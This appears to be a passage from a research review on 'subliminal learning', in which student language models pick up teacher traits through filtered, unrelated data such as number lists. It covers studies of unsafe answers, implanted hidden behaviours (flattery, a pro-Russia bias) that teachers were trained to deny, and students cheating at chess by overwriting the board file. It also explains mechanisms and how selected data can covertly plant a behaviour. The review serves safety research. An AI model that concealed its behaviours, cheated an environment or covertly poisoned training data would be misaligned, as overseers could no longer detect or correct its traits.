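A ratio of 0 means the student acquired none of the teacher's change, and 1 means it acquired all of it. For example, the Llama teacher's unsafe rate rose from 1% to 94% under fairly strong steering. Its student reached 25%, compared with 2% for the control student, so the ratio is (25 − 2)/(94 − 1), or about 0.25.

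| Steering strength | None | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher, unsafe answers | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-2 student, unsafe answers | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama-2 transfer ratio | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher, unsafe answers | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student, unsafe answers | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
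| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The Llama students stayed almost as safe as the control until the teacher was badly compromised, while the Qwen students became steadily less safe. A developer who tested only Llama with a mildly compromised teacher might wrongly conclude that the trait does not pass to students.

The exact ratios are uncertain. With 100 requests per model, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% result runs from about 50% to 69%. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate. The filter removed repetitive and failed answers, but not answers whose wording revealed a less cautious teacher, so part of the transfer may have come from visible traces in the data. The experiment did not include teachers steered in random directions, which would have shown whether disturbing the teacher in any way makes its students less safe.

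### A different trait from the teacher's

Researchers usually test the student for the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also tested for other traits and found that a student may acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that prefers emerald can raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

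They worked with sets of 30 traits, such as 30 colours or 30 animals. For each teacher trait z and each possible answer z′, they calculated

SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log [p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q)]

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the student gives the answer z′ before and after training. The results form a 30-by-30 table called the trait-transfer matrix. Its diagonal shows how strongly each teacher passed on its own trait, and the other entries show how the probabilities of other answers changed.

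The 900 comparisons, one for each teacher, covered 30 combinations of model, trait category and data type. In 678 of them (75.3%), some other trait gained more than the teacher's. The teacher's trait came first about a quarter of the time, far more often than the one in 30 expected by chance. In 56.4% of the comparisons, a trait from the same group as the teacher's, such as another shade of red, gained more than the teacher's.

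The researchers tracked one student of a teacher that favored vermilion throughout its training. After 50 steps, the student's probabilities of answering red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion were all higher than a control student's by similar amounts. By the end, its probability of answering red was more than 50,000 times the control's, a ratio possible only because the control almost never gave that answer. Its probability of answering vermilion was only 17% higher, so a test for vermilion alone would have found almost nothing.

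In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a model that handles both text and images. "Hawk" gained more than "eagle" in students of eagle-loving teachers, and "scarlet" gained more than "crimson" in students of crimson-loving teachers. Among 30 possible answers, the teacher's own trait gained the most in only 5 of 30 students.

In some reported failures, a related trait may therefore have passed instead. If misaligned dispositions also come in related groups, a developer who knew exactly what was wrong with a teacher could still test its student for the wrong trait. The experiments so far cover only simple categories such as colours, animals, trees and cities.

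### Removing every visible example

A favourite colour is much simpler than most traits that worry developers. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used teachers with 14 more complex behaviours, including flattery, a subtle bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests, and a cheerfulness that grows as a conversation continues. Other researchers had implanted these behaviours in copies of Llama-3.3-70B by training the copies on documents that described the behaviours, and had then trained the copies to deny having them.

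The teachers answered ordinary chat requests. Students that started from the original Llama-3.3-70B learned from the teachers' probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The researchers then asked each student 50 questions about itself, such as what makes it different from other assistants, and another model judged whether the answers described the implanted behaviour. Under the most direct of three system prompts, students described the behaviour in an average of 65% of answers, measured at each student's best point in training.

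A student might guess a plausible behaviour, so the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that had none of the behaviours. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, its student gave a matching description at most 1.5% of the time. It described the other two, seeking an emotional bond with users and self-promotion, 16.5% of the time each. The untrained model described these two 9% and 6.5% of the time, respectively, while students of teachers that had them did so 100% and 97% of the time.

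The chat data contained visible examples of many of the behaviours, and the students could have learned from those. To test this, the researchers had a second model label every training example that displayed the teacher's behaviour. The labelled share ranged across behaviours from about 0.01% to more than 80% (for flattery). The researchers then trained one set of students on all the data and another on the data without the labelled examples. Both sets learned only from the teachers' text, because the token probabilities could reveal a behaviour that the text did not. Removing the labelled examples made no significant difference to how often students described the behaviours.

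The labelling model could have missed subtle examples, but the growing cheerfulness provides evidence that doesn't depend on its labels. Each training example contained a single reply, so none could show a teacher becoming more cheerful over a conversation. When questioned most directly, students still described this behaviour in more than 80% of answers. In six examples, the teacher attributed growing cheerfulness to other characters, but removing these along with other examples did not lower the rate.

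### Is a favourite animal a preference?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defines a model's preference for an animal as the proportion of its answers to preference questions that contain the animal's name. A student could score highly without favouring owls in any deeper sense, if training had only made "owl" a more prominent word and the question asked for an animal. Prasanna and colleagues raise this objection to their own separate experiments, which used animal preferences as a substitute for misalignment.

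Blank and colleagues note that a student of a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its least favourite animal. They offer this as evidence against the idea that training makes the word "cat" more likely everywhere, since the word should then presumably appear in that answer too. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the original model may almost never give that answer either. If training made "cat" eight times as likely everywhere, an answer that began at 8% would become common, while one that began at 0.01% would still be too rare to notice.

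Amjith and colleagues tested the objection by training students on the outputs of teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students of cat-hating teachers almost never named a cat, while the third did so 60% of the time. For cats, the students seem to have picked up the subject but not reliably the teacher's attitude toward it.

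The researchers found a similar result when they used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. Even when the prompt asked for a hated animal, the generator drew cats more often, by 25.2 percentage points with students of cat-loving teachers and 15.1 points with students of cat-hating teachers.

For other traits, prominence alone cannot explain the transfer. Students of teachers prompted to love crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of teachers prompted to hate it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%. The loving and hating prompts mentioned the colour or animal equally often and differed only in attitude. Prominence may still explain part of the effect, since even students of teachers prompted to hate owls or crimson gave those words a higher probability than the original model did.

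A student can also acquire the attitude without expressing it. Amjith and colleagues compared the changes in students' weights with the model's internal representations of 12,688 English words. "Disgusting" was the best match for all 19 students of teachers that hated cats, owls or crimson, and for none of the 30 students of affectionate teachers. Asking a student for its favourite animal can therefore count a prominent word as a preference or miss an attitude the student has acquired.

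### From answers to actions

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. They then trained students on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, after removing anything about spelling or counting letters. The students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while control students scored 26.6%. With a different LoRA setting for both teacher and student, accuracy reached 59.8%. Making a word more prominent could not produce this improvement, because the correct answer changes with every question.

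The same researchers also tested models in a chess environment where the only way to win is to cheat, for example by overwriting the file that records the board. They steered a teacher until it tried to cheat in every game, then trained three students on its number sequences, using its token probabilities. The students cheated in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unsteered teacher, and of teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3% of games. It is therefore unlikely that training on numbers, or steering the teacher in an arbitrary direction, was enough to cause the cheating.

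These results are better evidence about misalignment than the transfer of a preference for an animal, but they do not show that a student has acquired its teacher's goals. A model with a goal would pursue it in many situations and by different means. The chess students cheated in one environment, the one for which the researchers had steered the teacher. Konig and colleagues measured unsafe answers, which a student may give because it has become worse at refusing, without aiming to cause harm. In the study by Prasanna and colleagues, the student models described their teachers' behaviours, but a model could describe a behaviour accurately without adopting it.

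Dubiński and colleagues chose skills and chess because more serious forms of misalignment, such as secret loyalty to a person or government, are hard to produce and measure reliably. They argue that such traits might pass between models in the same way, but they did not test this.

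## How can unrelated data carry a trait?

A model uses the same weights to generate lists of numbers and to answer questions about animals. Training a student to imitate a teacher's numbers changes the student's weights, so it may also change the student's answers about animals, even though the numbers have nothing to do with animals. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why those answers would move towards the teacher's, some based on the weights and others on particular tokens in the data or the model's internal activations.

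### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that a student tends to move towards its teacher if both start from the same weights. Kitkana and Arora point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) that the argument covers only a single training step.

Let the student's weights be the common start, and let the teacher's be the common start plus a small change D. The matrix J holds the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. For a small D, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JD. If the student trains to reduce the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's, one small step changes its weights by

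step = η JᵀJD

where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. The inner product of this step with D shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's general direction:

D · step = η DᵀJᵀJD = η|JD|² ≥ 0

The result is a squared length, so it is never negative. It is zero only if, to a first approximation, the teacher's change does not affect the outputs that the student imitates.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and D = (3, −1). The teacher's output is higher than the student's by 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1. The student raises its output by moving along J, which increases both weights. Since the teacher's first weight went up and its second went down, the student's first weight moves towards the teacher's and its second moves away. The inner product of J and D is still positive, at 1.

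With a learning rate of 0.2, the student's weights change by (0.2, 0.4) and its output matches the teacher's exactly. But the squared distance between their weights falls only from 10 to 9.8, so a student can match one output perfectly and remain almost as far from its teacher as before. Also matching a second output that depended on the weights in a different way would bring it much closer.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the outputs mean, so it could explain how a trait transfers through numbers. Suppose the teacher acquired a preference for owls through one small training step on answers that express that preference. D then points in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on those answers. Any small student step that has a positive inner product with D also reduces that loss, even if the student trains only on numbers.

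The argument holds only if the changes are small and both models have the same starting point. If the student starts elsewhere, the two models differ mostly in ways that have nothing to do with owls, so a step that narrows the gap doesn't necessarily bring the student closer to loving owls. The gap may also be too large for J to describe.

Even when these assumptions hold, the argument proves little about behaviour. It gives the direction of the student's first step, but not how much of the trait the student acquires. Most teachers also acquire a trait over many steps, in which case moving in the direction of D may not strengthen the trait. In the example, if the trait depended only on the second weight, the student's step would weaken it.

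The argument also does not apply directly to most of the animal experiments, in which a system prompt gave the teacher its preference. A prompt does not change the weights, so D is zero. Extending the argument to these experiments requires assuming that some small change in the weights would affect the outputs much as the prompt does.

### The digit classifier

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect of shared starting weights in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora repeated the demonstration 100 times. Their network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on labelled images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

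The student's training data contained no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs. The student still classified 55.3% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

The digit outputs and the extra outputs share the network's hidden layers. Learning to recognise digits changed the teacher's hidden layers, which changed its extra outputs, and the student adjusted its own hidden layers to match. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by training only parts of a similar student. A normally trained student reached 75.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 73.1% when only the hidden layers could change, and 8.4%, no better than guessing, when only the connections to the extra outputs could change. A student that started from different random weights reached 9.5%.

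Kitkana and Arora also studied the steps after the first. At each step, they compared the direction that would best imitate the extra outputs with the direction that would best improve digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive in 78% of steps. When they removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. The slight alignment was therefore the main cause of the transfer in this network.

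Li and colleagues extended the theory to many training steps. They split the student's change into three parts. One can never point away from the teacher's learning, as in the single-step argument, but the other two can point either way. They expect these two to behave like noise and average out over training, which they do not prove, though it fits the measurements.

Meaningless data can transmit more than meaningful data. The student learned more from noise images than from real images of digits, and one proposed explanation is that noise may exercise more of the hidden layers. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar order with a teacher biased toward cats. Students named cats in 90.8% of answers after training on number lists, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after medical answers, compared with 3.2% without the bias. This test gives the explanation only modest support, because it used one animal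 and the three kinds of data differ in more than their variety.

### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

Some numbers may be linked to owls inside the model, which could explain how number lists can teach it a preference for owls. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus et al., 2025) proposes that certain pairs of tokens are entangled, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely.

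A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final internal state by an output vector for that token. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but each vector has only a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Suppose the vectors for "owl" and "087" both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.1. A change along the owl vector that raises the score of "owl" by 5 also raises the score of "087" by 0.5. That makes "087" about 1.65 times as likely as before, relative to a number whose vector is at right angles to the owl vector.

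On this explanation, a teacher model with a preference for owls outputs "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would. The student learns to make "087" more likely and, because the link between "087" and "owl" works both ways, "owl" becomes more likely as well.

Zur and colleagues looked for such pairs by telling Qwen2.5-7B to love an animal, asking for its favourite animal, and noting which numbers became more likely as answers. They then reversed the test by telling the model to love a number. Telling it to love 23 raised the share of answers naming cats from 1% to 90%. This method worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas training on number lists had worked for 7. Teachers that loved an animal also usually included its linked numbers in their lists more often than other teachers did.

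If the signal lies in rare numbers, removing them should weaken the transfer. Zur and colleagues had a GPT-4.1 nano teacher write only tokens it gave a probability above 5%. Students then acquired the love of owls about 28% of the time, down from 60%. Rare tokens carried some of the preference, but much of it transferred without them.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four findings that the word "entangled" can also cover. The animal and the number may become more likely together, their output vectors may point in similar directions, a researcher may be able to read the animal from the model's internal state, or that state may control the answer. Evidence for one does not establish the others. For example, telling a model to love 23 tests whether the number affects the answer, but not whether similar output vectors are the reason.

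*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested the output vectors more directly. The researchers trained a student on a teacher's token probabilities for random input, then replaced the output vector of the trait's token with other vectors and left the rest of the student unchanged. Vectors that did not overlap with those of related tokens produced no transfer, and transfer tended to increase with overlap. In the number-list experiment, entanglement also contributed but was not the main cause.

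Blank and colleagues report that preferences still passed from teacher to student when Schrodi and colleagues excluded entangled tokens from the training data. Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens.

Suppose a cat-loving teacher continues a list with "362", where an owl-loving teacher would have written "518", and both then write a comma. Only the number helps to distinguish the two teachers, and it needs no special link to cats to do so. Tokens that distinguish teachers in this way are a small fraction of the data, but according to Nief and colleagues, students stopped picking up the teacher's preference when training ignored those tokens.

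Nief and colleagues varied how randomly the teacher chose its numbers, which bears on both explanations. A preference for cats passed most strongly when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, which would exclude rare tokens. But a preference for eagles passed more strongly when the teacher chose more randomly, so rare tokens may still matter for some traits.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not why learning to write "362" should make a student model prefer cats. Entanglement is one explanation, though evidently an incomplete one.

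### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues propose that a system prompt acts largely like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector itself. They call this steering vector distillation. If h is a model's activations at a given layer and x is a request for numbers, they define

v_teacher = average over x of [h_original(trait prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)]

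v_student = average over x of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)]

The teacher vector is the average change that the instruction to love cats makes in the original model. The student vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes without that instruction. If the proposal is right, the two vectors should point in similar directions.

The student's vector became steadily more similar to the teacher's as the student trained. Vectors from students of a neutral teacher had little similarity to any of the teacher vectors, with a cosine of about 0.1. The vectors might have resembled one another only because they all came from requests for numbers. But when the researchers subtracted what the vectors for different traits had in common, each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and was nearly unrelated to the other teachers' vectors.

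Similar directions do not prove that the vectors cause the preference, so the researchers tested whether each vector was sufficient and necessary:

- **Teacher vector, sufficient:** They removed the system prompt and added only the vector while the teacher wrote its lists. Students trained on these lists still acquired the preference.
- **Teacher vector, necessary:** They kept the system prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activations. Students acquired almost none of the preference.
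- **Student vector, sufficient:** They added the vector to the original model, which began to name the animal much more often without any fine-tuning.
- **Student vector, necessary:** They reset the trained student's activations along the vector to the original model's values. This removed more than half of the preference.

The results were similar for preferences that passed through code and paraphrased text, and for a teacher that had acquired its preference by fine-tuning. However, the vectors only partly explain the transfer. In Qwen, adding the student vector produced a weaker preference than fine-tuning did, and removing the vector left part of the preference in place. The researchers also chose the layers and strengths separately for different experiments, which made it easier to find a vector that worked.

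The proposal also helps predict which traits will pass to students. Blank and colleagues added the teacher vectors for 16 animals to the original model and recorded how often it named each one. This rate correlated with how often trained students named the animal (0.75, where 1 is perfect). For the four animals that Qwen students never came to prefer, adding the vector had no effect. The peacock vector worked well, although that preference passed only after longer training. A very strong vector can make a model name the animal in answer to any question, so for Llama and OLMo the researchers counted only vector strengths at which the model rarely named the animal as its least favourite.

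A student can learn a steering vector without visibly changing its behaviour. The researchers steered teachers with vectors for traits such as happiness and pirate speech, and with random vectors. Students trained on numbers generated by these teachers learned to imitate every vector, but their behaviour changed recognisably only if the vector clearly affected the teacher's behaviour.

Adding the vector makes the model more likely to mention cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, for reasons peculiar to that model. A filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the meaningless numbers. The student can imitate these numbers by learning the vector, and then it mentions cats too.

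*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* provides some evidence that the link between preference and numbers is accidental. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. If the link depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer. They tried only one way of adding noise, so they could not establish that accidental links are the main cause in an unaltered model.

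### Why the optimiser matters

Whether a student learns the teacher vector depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. Blank and colleagues found that when a student trains on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher, the gradient has a small but consistent component along the teacher vector. Students acquired the preference for cats when trained with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even when both reached a similar training loss.

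SGD uses the same learning rate for every weight, while Adam adjusts the rate for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. Suppose one weight has a gradient that swings between +100 and −100, and another has a steady gradient of 0.1. Under SGD, a rate low enough to keep the first weight stable hardly moves the second, whereas Adam lets the second move steadily. In the experiment, a small share of the LoRA weights had very large gradients, like the first weight in this example. When the researchers froze those weights and trained the rest at a single learning rate, the preference transferred without Adam's continual adjustments.

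Nief and colleagues report that training with SGD can also transmit a preference if the developer tunes its settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result. The digit classifier also transmits its trait under plain SGD, so subliminal learning does not always require Adam.

The steering-vector explanation does not apply to the digit classifier. Blank and colleagues trained a student that could change only its bias terms, which are constants added to each layer's activations and so act like a steering vector. The student's accuracy stayed near 10%. For that network, the shared starting point remains the better explanation.

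### How weak signals add up

A single list of numbers says very little about which animal the teacher prefers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, examined how thousands of such lists could add up to a preference. They measure each response r to a request p by its preference gap:

G(p, r) = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

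The average runs over several neutral prompts. If a cat-loving model is twice as likely as a neutral one to write a list, the gap for that list is log 2, or about 0.69. Some of the teacher's lists will have negative gaps, but the expected gap cannot be negative because it is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences between the prompted and neutral models. It is positive whenever the prompt changes how likely the responses are.

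Liu and colleagues then define a trait direction d, which runs from the model's representation of neutral prompts to its representation of the trait prompt. They express the student's total movement along it as

drift = Σₜ ηₜ γₜ Gₜ + remainder, where γₜ = dᵀJₜJₜᵀd / |d|² ≥ 0

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, Gₜ is the gap of the example used, and Jₜ is the derivative of the model's representation with respect to its weights. The factor γₜ is one squared length divided by another, so it cannot be negative, for the same reason as in the argument from a shared start. Examples with positive gaps therefore push the student towards the trait. The remainder contains everything else, including other effects of the same examples.

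The formula guarantees drift towards the trait only if the sum outweighs the remainder, and no one has proved when that will happen. Liu and colleagues tested the formula in Qwen and Llama with two traits, a love of owls and a tendency to give malicious answers. An example's gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the change from training on that example alone. They then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85.

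The higher figures are consistent with a weak signal that accumulates, but they compare group averages, and averaging removes much of the variation between examples. Part of the increase may therefore come from averaging rather than from longer training. In further tests, Qwen students showed more of each trait after training on examples with larger gaps. The pattern was much less clear in Llama students. For owls, only the group with the largest gaps stood out.

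Selection can produce a similar effect in data that no biased teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with an ordinary preference dataset, in which each request has a chosen response and a rejected one. They scored each pair by how much a system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, increased the model's preference for the chosen response. They then trained a student on the highest-scoring pairs, without the system prompt. The student answered in Spanish although the dataset contained no Spanish. The method also transferred animal preferences and the persona of an evil ruler.

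Their explanation rests on an approximation that earlier experiments support:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

Each system prompt s has a vector φ(s), and each request-response pair (p, r) has a vector ψ(p, r), both with around 10,000 dimensions. The behaviour a prompt produces corresponds to the direction v = φ(s) − φ(no prompt). Almost any training example has a small positive or negative component along v, even if its subject is unrelated to that behaviour.

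Suppose each example has a component of +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. In 10,000 random examples, the components largely cancel, adding up to about 1 in either direction. If a developer selects 10,000 examples with positive components, they add up to 100. The selected examples have a strong combined effect even though none looks suspicious on its own. A biased teacher produces a similar selection without deliberate filtering, because it tends to write the lists that its prompt makes more likely.

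In lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) state two further assumptions. Fine-tuning must mainly change the model's default position, φ(no prompt), and leave the vectors for examples nearly fixed. Those vectors must also be roughly the same in different models, or data selected with one model would not affect another.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Several of these explanations describe different parts of the same process. The signal appears in the data at divergence tokens, the preference gap measures its strength in each example, and the student may learn a steering vector from it. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found evidence for three of the explanations together, using teachers that favoured a particular letter in multiple-choice questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, ignoring divergence tokens during training reduced the transfer fourfold,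 to within the range of noise. The overlap between output vectors predicted which letters transferred most strongly, and a direction in the later layers' activations carried the bias.

The evidence conflicts on whether students of prompted teachers learn a steering vector. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compared them with students of teachers that were steered directly. The students of steered teachers closely imitated the steering vector at the layer where it was applied, but the students of prompted teachers showed no such match. The researchers then froze the student's weights and trained only a vector on the number lists. This transmitted the preference better than LoRA when the teacher was steered, but failed when the teacher was prompted.

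Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. The study that found no match calculated its vectors from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the prompt that had given the teacher its preference. That study also trained each vector at a single layer, while Blank and colleagues applied some of theirs at every layer. The two studies also used different models. So a prompt may act like a vector only in some models, or only when the vector is applied at several layers.

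The student's change may also depend on context. When Nief and colleagues applied a Qwen student's LoRA correction only while it processed the word "Qwen" in its default system prompt, the student kept most of its preference for cats or eagles. It kept little of that preference when they applied the correction everywhere except at that word. Blank and colleagues' student vector is an average, which would hide such differences between positions.

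Researchers also disagree about why some traits fail to pass. Blank and colleagues attribute the failures to the model, in which some traits lack a vector that can change behaviour. They also found that preferences passed under LoRA but not full fine-tuning, though others dispute this result. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) place more weight on how the student trains. They show that, with unlimited unfiltered data, no system prompt would explain a prompted teacher's lists better than the one it actually had, and under mild conditions no other prompt would explain them equally well, so the prompt could in principle be identified from the data.

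Researchers developed a method that searches for a prompt that would make a model likely to produce the data. Given number lists from Qwen teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the method recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also recovered the trait from some datasets that had failed to pass it to a student. When the researchers added extra tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens, some of the models that had shown no transfer began to acquire the trait. Data may therefore still carry a trait that a student didn't acquire, and a different training method could transfer it.

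The explanations also differ on how much the transmission of a trait depends on the particular model. If accidental links between cats and certain numbers carry the preference, as Blank and colleagues' explanation implies, a model with different links should not acquire it. But Aden-Ali and colleagues used selected preference data to transmit behaviour between model families, as one would expect if different models represent ordinary text in similar ways. Both explanations could be right, since transmission through number lists may depend on links peculiar to a model, while ordinary text can also carry associations that many models share.

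## Does a different base model stop the transfer?

In clean-room software development, the second team has never seen the original program. The nearest equivalent for a language model is probably a student whose base model differs from its teacher's. The student still trains on the teacher's text, but the mathematical argument that assumes shared starting weights no longer applies. A developer could easily make this a rule, for example by training Llama students only on text from Qwen teachers.

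### Early failures between model families

The first results suggested that a different base model would stop the transfer. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Traits also passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which, according to Prasanna and colleagues, share an initialisation but had different post-training.

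Dubiński and colleagues found that a skill also failed to transfer to a different base model. Their Qwen teacher, which was good at counting letters, had improved a Qwen student's counting through answers to unrelated requests. After training on such answers, a student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for the original model. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

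Blank and colleagues explain such failures with their steering vectors. A vector's effect on the choice of numbers is specific to one model, so learning its own cat vector would not help a student from another family imitate the teacher's numbers.

They tested this idea with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using four animal traits and six emotions. They added each model's own vector to its activations, then measured how well it predicted lists that either model had written under the trait prompt:

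relative improvement = (loss without vector − loss with vector) / loss without vector

The vectors reliably helped a model predict its own lists, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's. The vectors helped in every combination of two OLMo models with different post-training. The results fit the explanation, although the test measured prediction and did not involve training students across families.

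In later experiments with more data, some of the preference did transfer to a different base model. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, about a hundred times as many as most experiments use. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one training run, though smaller runs showed the same gap between the students.

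### Weights, data and size

Models from different families usually differ in their starting weights, pretraining text, size and architecture all at once, so when a trait fails to transfer between them, we can't tell which difference is responsible. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* separated these factors using small Pythia and OLMo models that had no post-training. The researchers trained students on number lists under many settings and counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

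| Difference between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: none | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Pythia: order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: none | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
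| OLMo: starting weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: starting weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Preferences transferred in every condition far more often than chance would explain, so none of these shared features is necessary, but a difference in any of them weakened the effect considerably. In Pythia, shared starting weights helped more than a shared data order. In OLMo, they gave no clear advantage over shared pretraining text.

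A pair of models can be unsafe even when the median is low. One Pythia student gained 61 points although it shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher. Many of the strongest Pythia results came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage. The OLMo students showed hardly any.

A developer may also be wrong about whether two models are separate. The public Pythia collection includes versions that supposedly began from different random weights. The researchers discovered that they had not, and had to retrain two models to make the comparison.

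A different base model gave less protection in on-policy distillation, where students learn from the teacher's token probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including Pythia with OLMo and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up a stronger preference from this teacher than from one built on the student's own base model.

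Much of this influence was only partly hidden, because the teacher's probabilities included the word "bear" and the names of other animals even though the text never mentioned bears. Almost none of the preference transferred from a 160-million-weight Pythia teacher to a 410-million-weight student when the researchers removed animal names from the teacher's probabilities. A student with the same base model as the teacher still acquired some of the preference when those names were removed.

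The direction of transfer matters too. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. A developer who finds no transfer from one model to another therefore cannot assume that there is none in the other direction.

### Implanted behaviours and animal preferences

Prasanna and colleagues varied the student model in their study of 14 implanted behaviours. Under the most direct questioning, the teachers disclosed their behaviours in 22% of answers. Students that started from the same model as the teachers, Llama-3.3-70B, did so in 65%, and students that started from Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same pretrained base but different post-training, did so in 63%. Starting the student from different weights therefore offers little protection if student and teacher descend from the same pretrained model.

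Students based on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, trained on identical data, disclosed the behaviours in only 18% of answers. This fits the idea that a different base model blocks the transfer, but these students were also about one-ninth the size. A small model might learn less from any teacher, or learn a behaviour without being able to describe it. Testing a 70B student from another family, or an 8B teacher with the same behaviours, would help separate these explanations.

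Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of transfer, because a student that doesn't disclose a behaviour may still have it. The researchers repeated the experiment with teachers trained by a different method to hide the same behaviours. The students shared their teachers' base model but disclosed the behaviours in only 7% of answers. The researchers suspect that these teachers had less awareness of their own behaviour to pass on, though the students may instead have learned to conceal the behaviours.

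A simpler trait passed easily between model families in the same study. A Qwen3-30B teacher, prompted to love owls, wolves or elephants, answered chat requests and mathematics problems. The researchers removed answers that contained the animal's name or any of 20 related words, and any that a judge model flagged. A Llama-3.3-70B student trained on the remaining answers named the teacher's animal 34% of the time on average. Mathematics answers alone passed on little of the preference, perhaps because they leave the teacher few choices about what to write.

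Prasanna and colleagues suggest that an animal preference transferred between model families because it is much simpler than the implanted behaviours. The kind of data probably matters too. Feng and colleagues also used a Qwen teacher and a Llama student, but their million number lists passed on far less than these 16,000 answers in ordinary language. The two studies used different model versions and sizes, so the comparison is rough.

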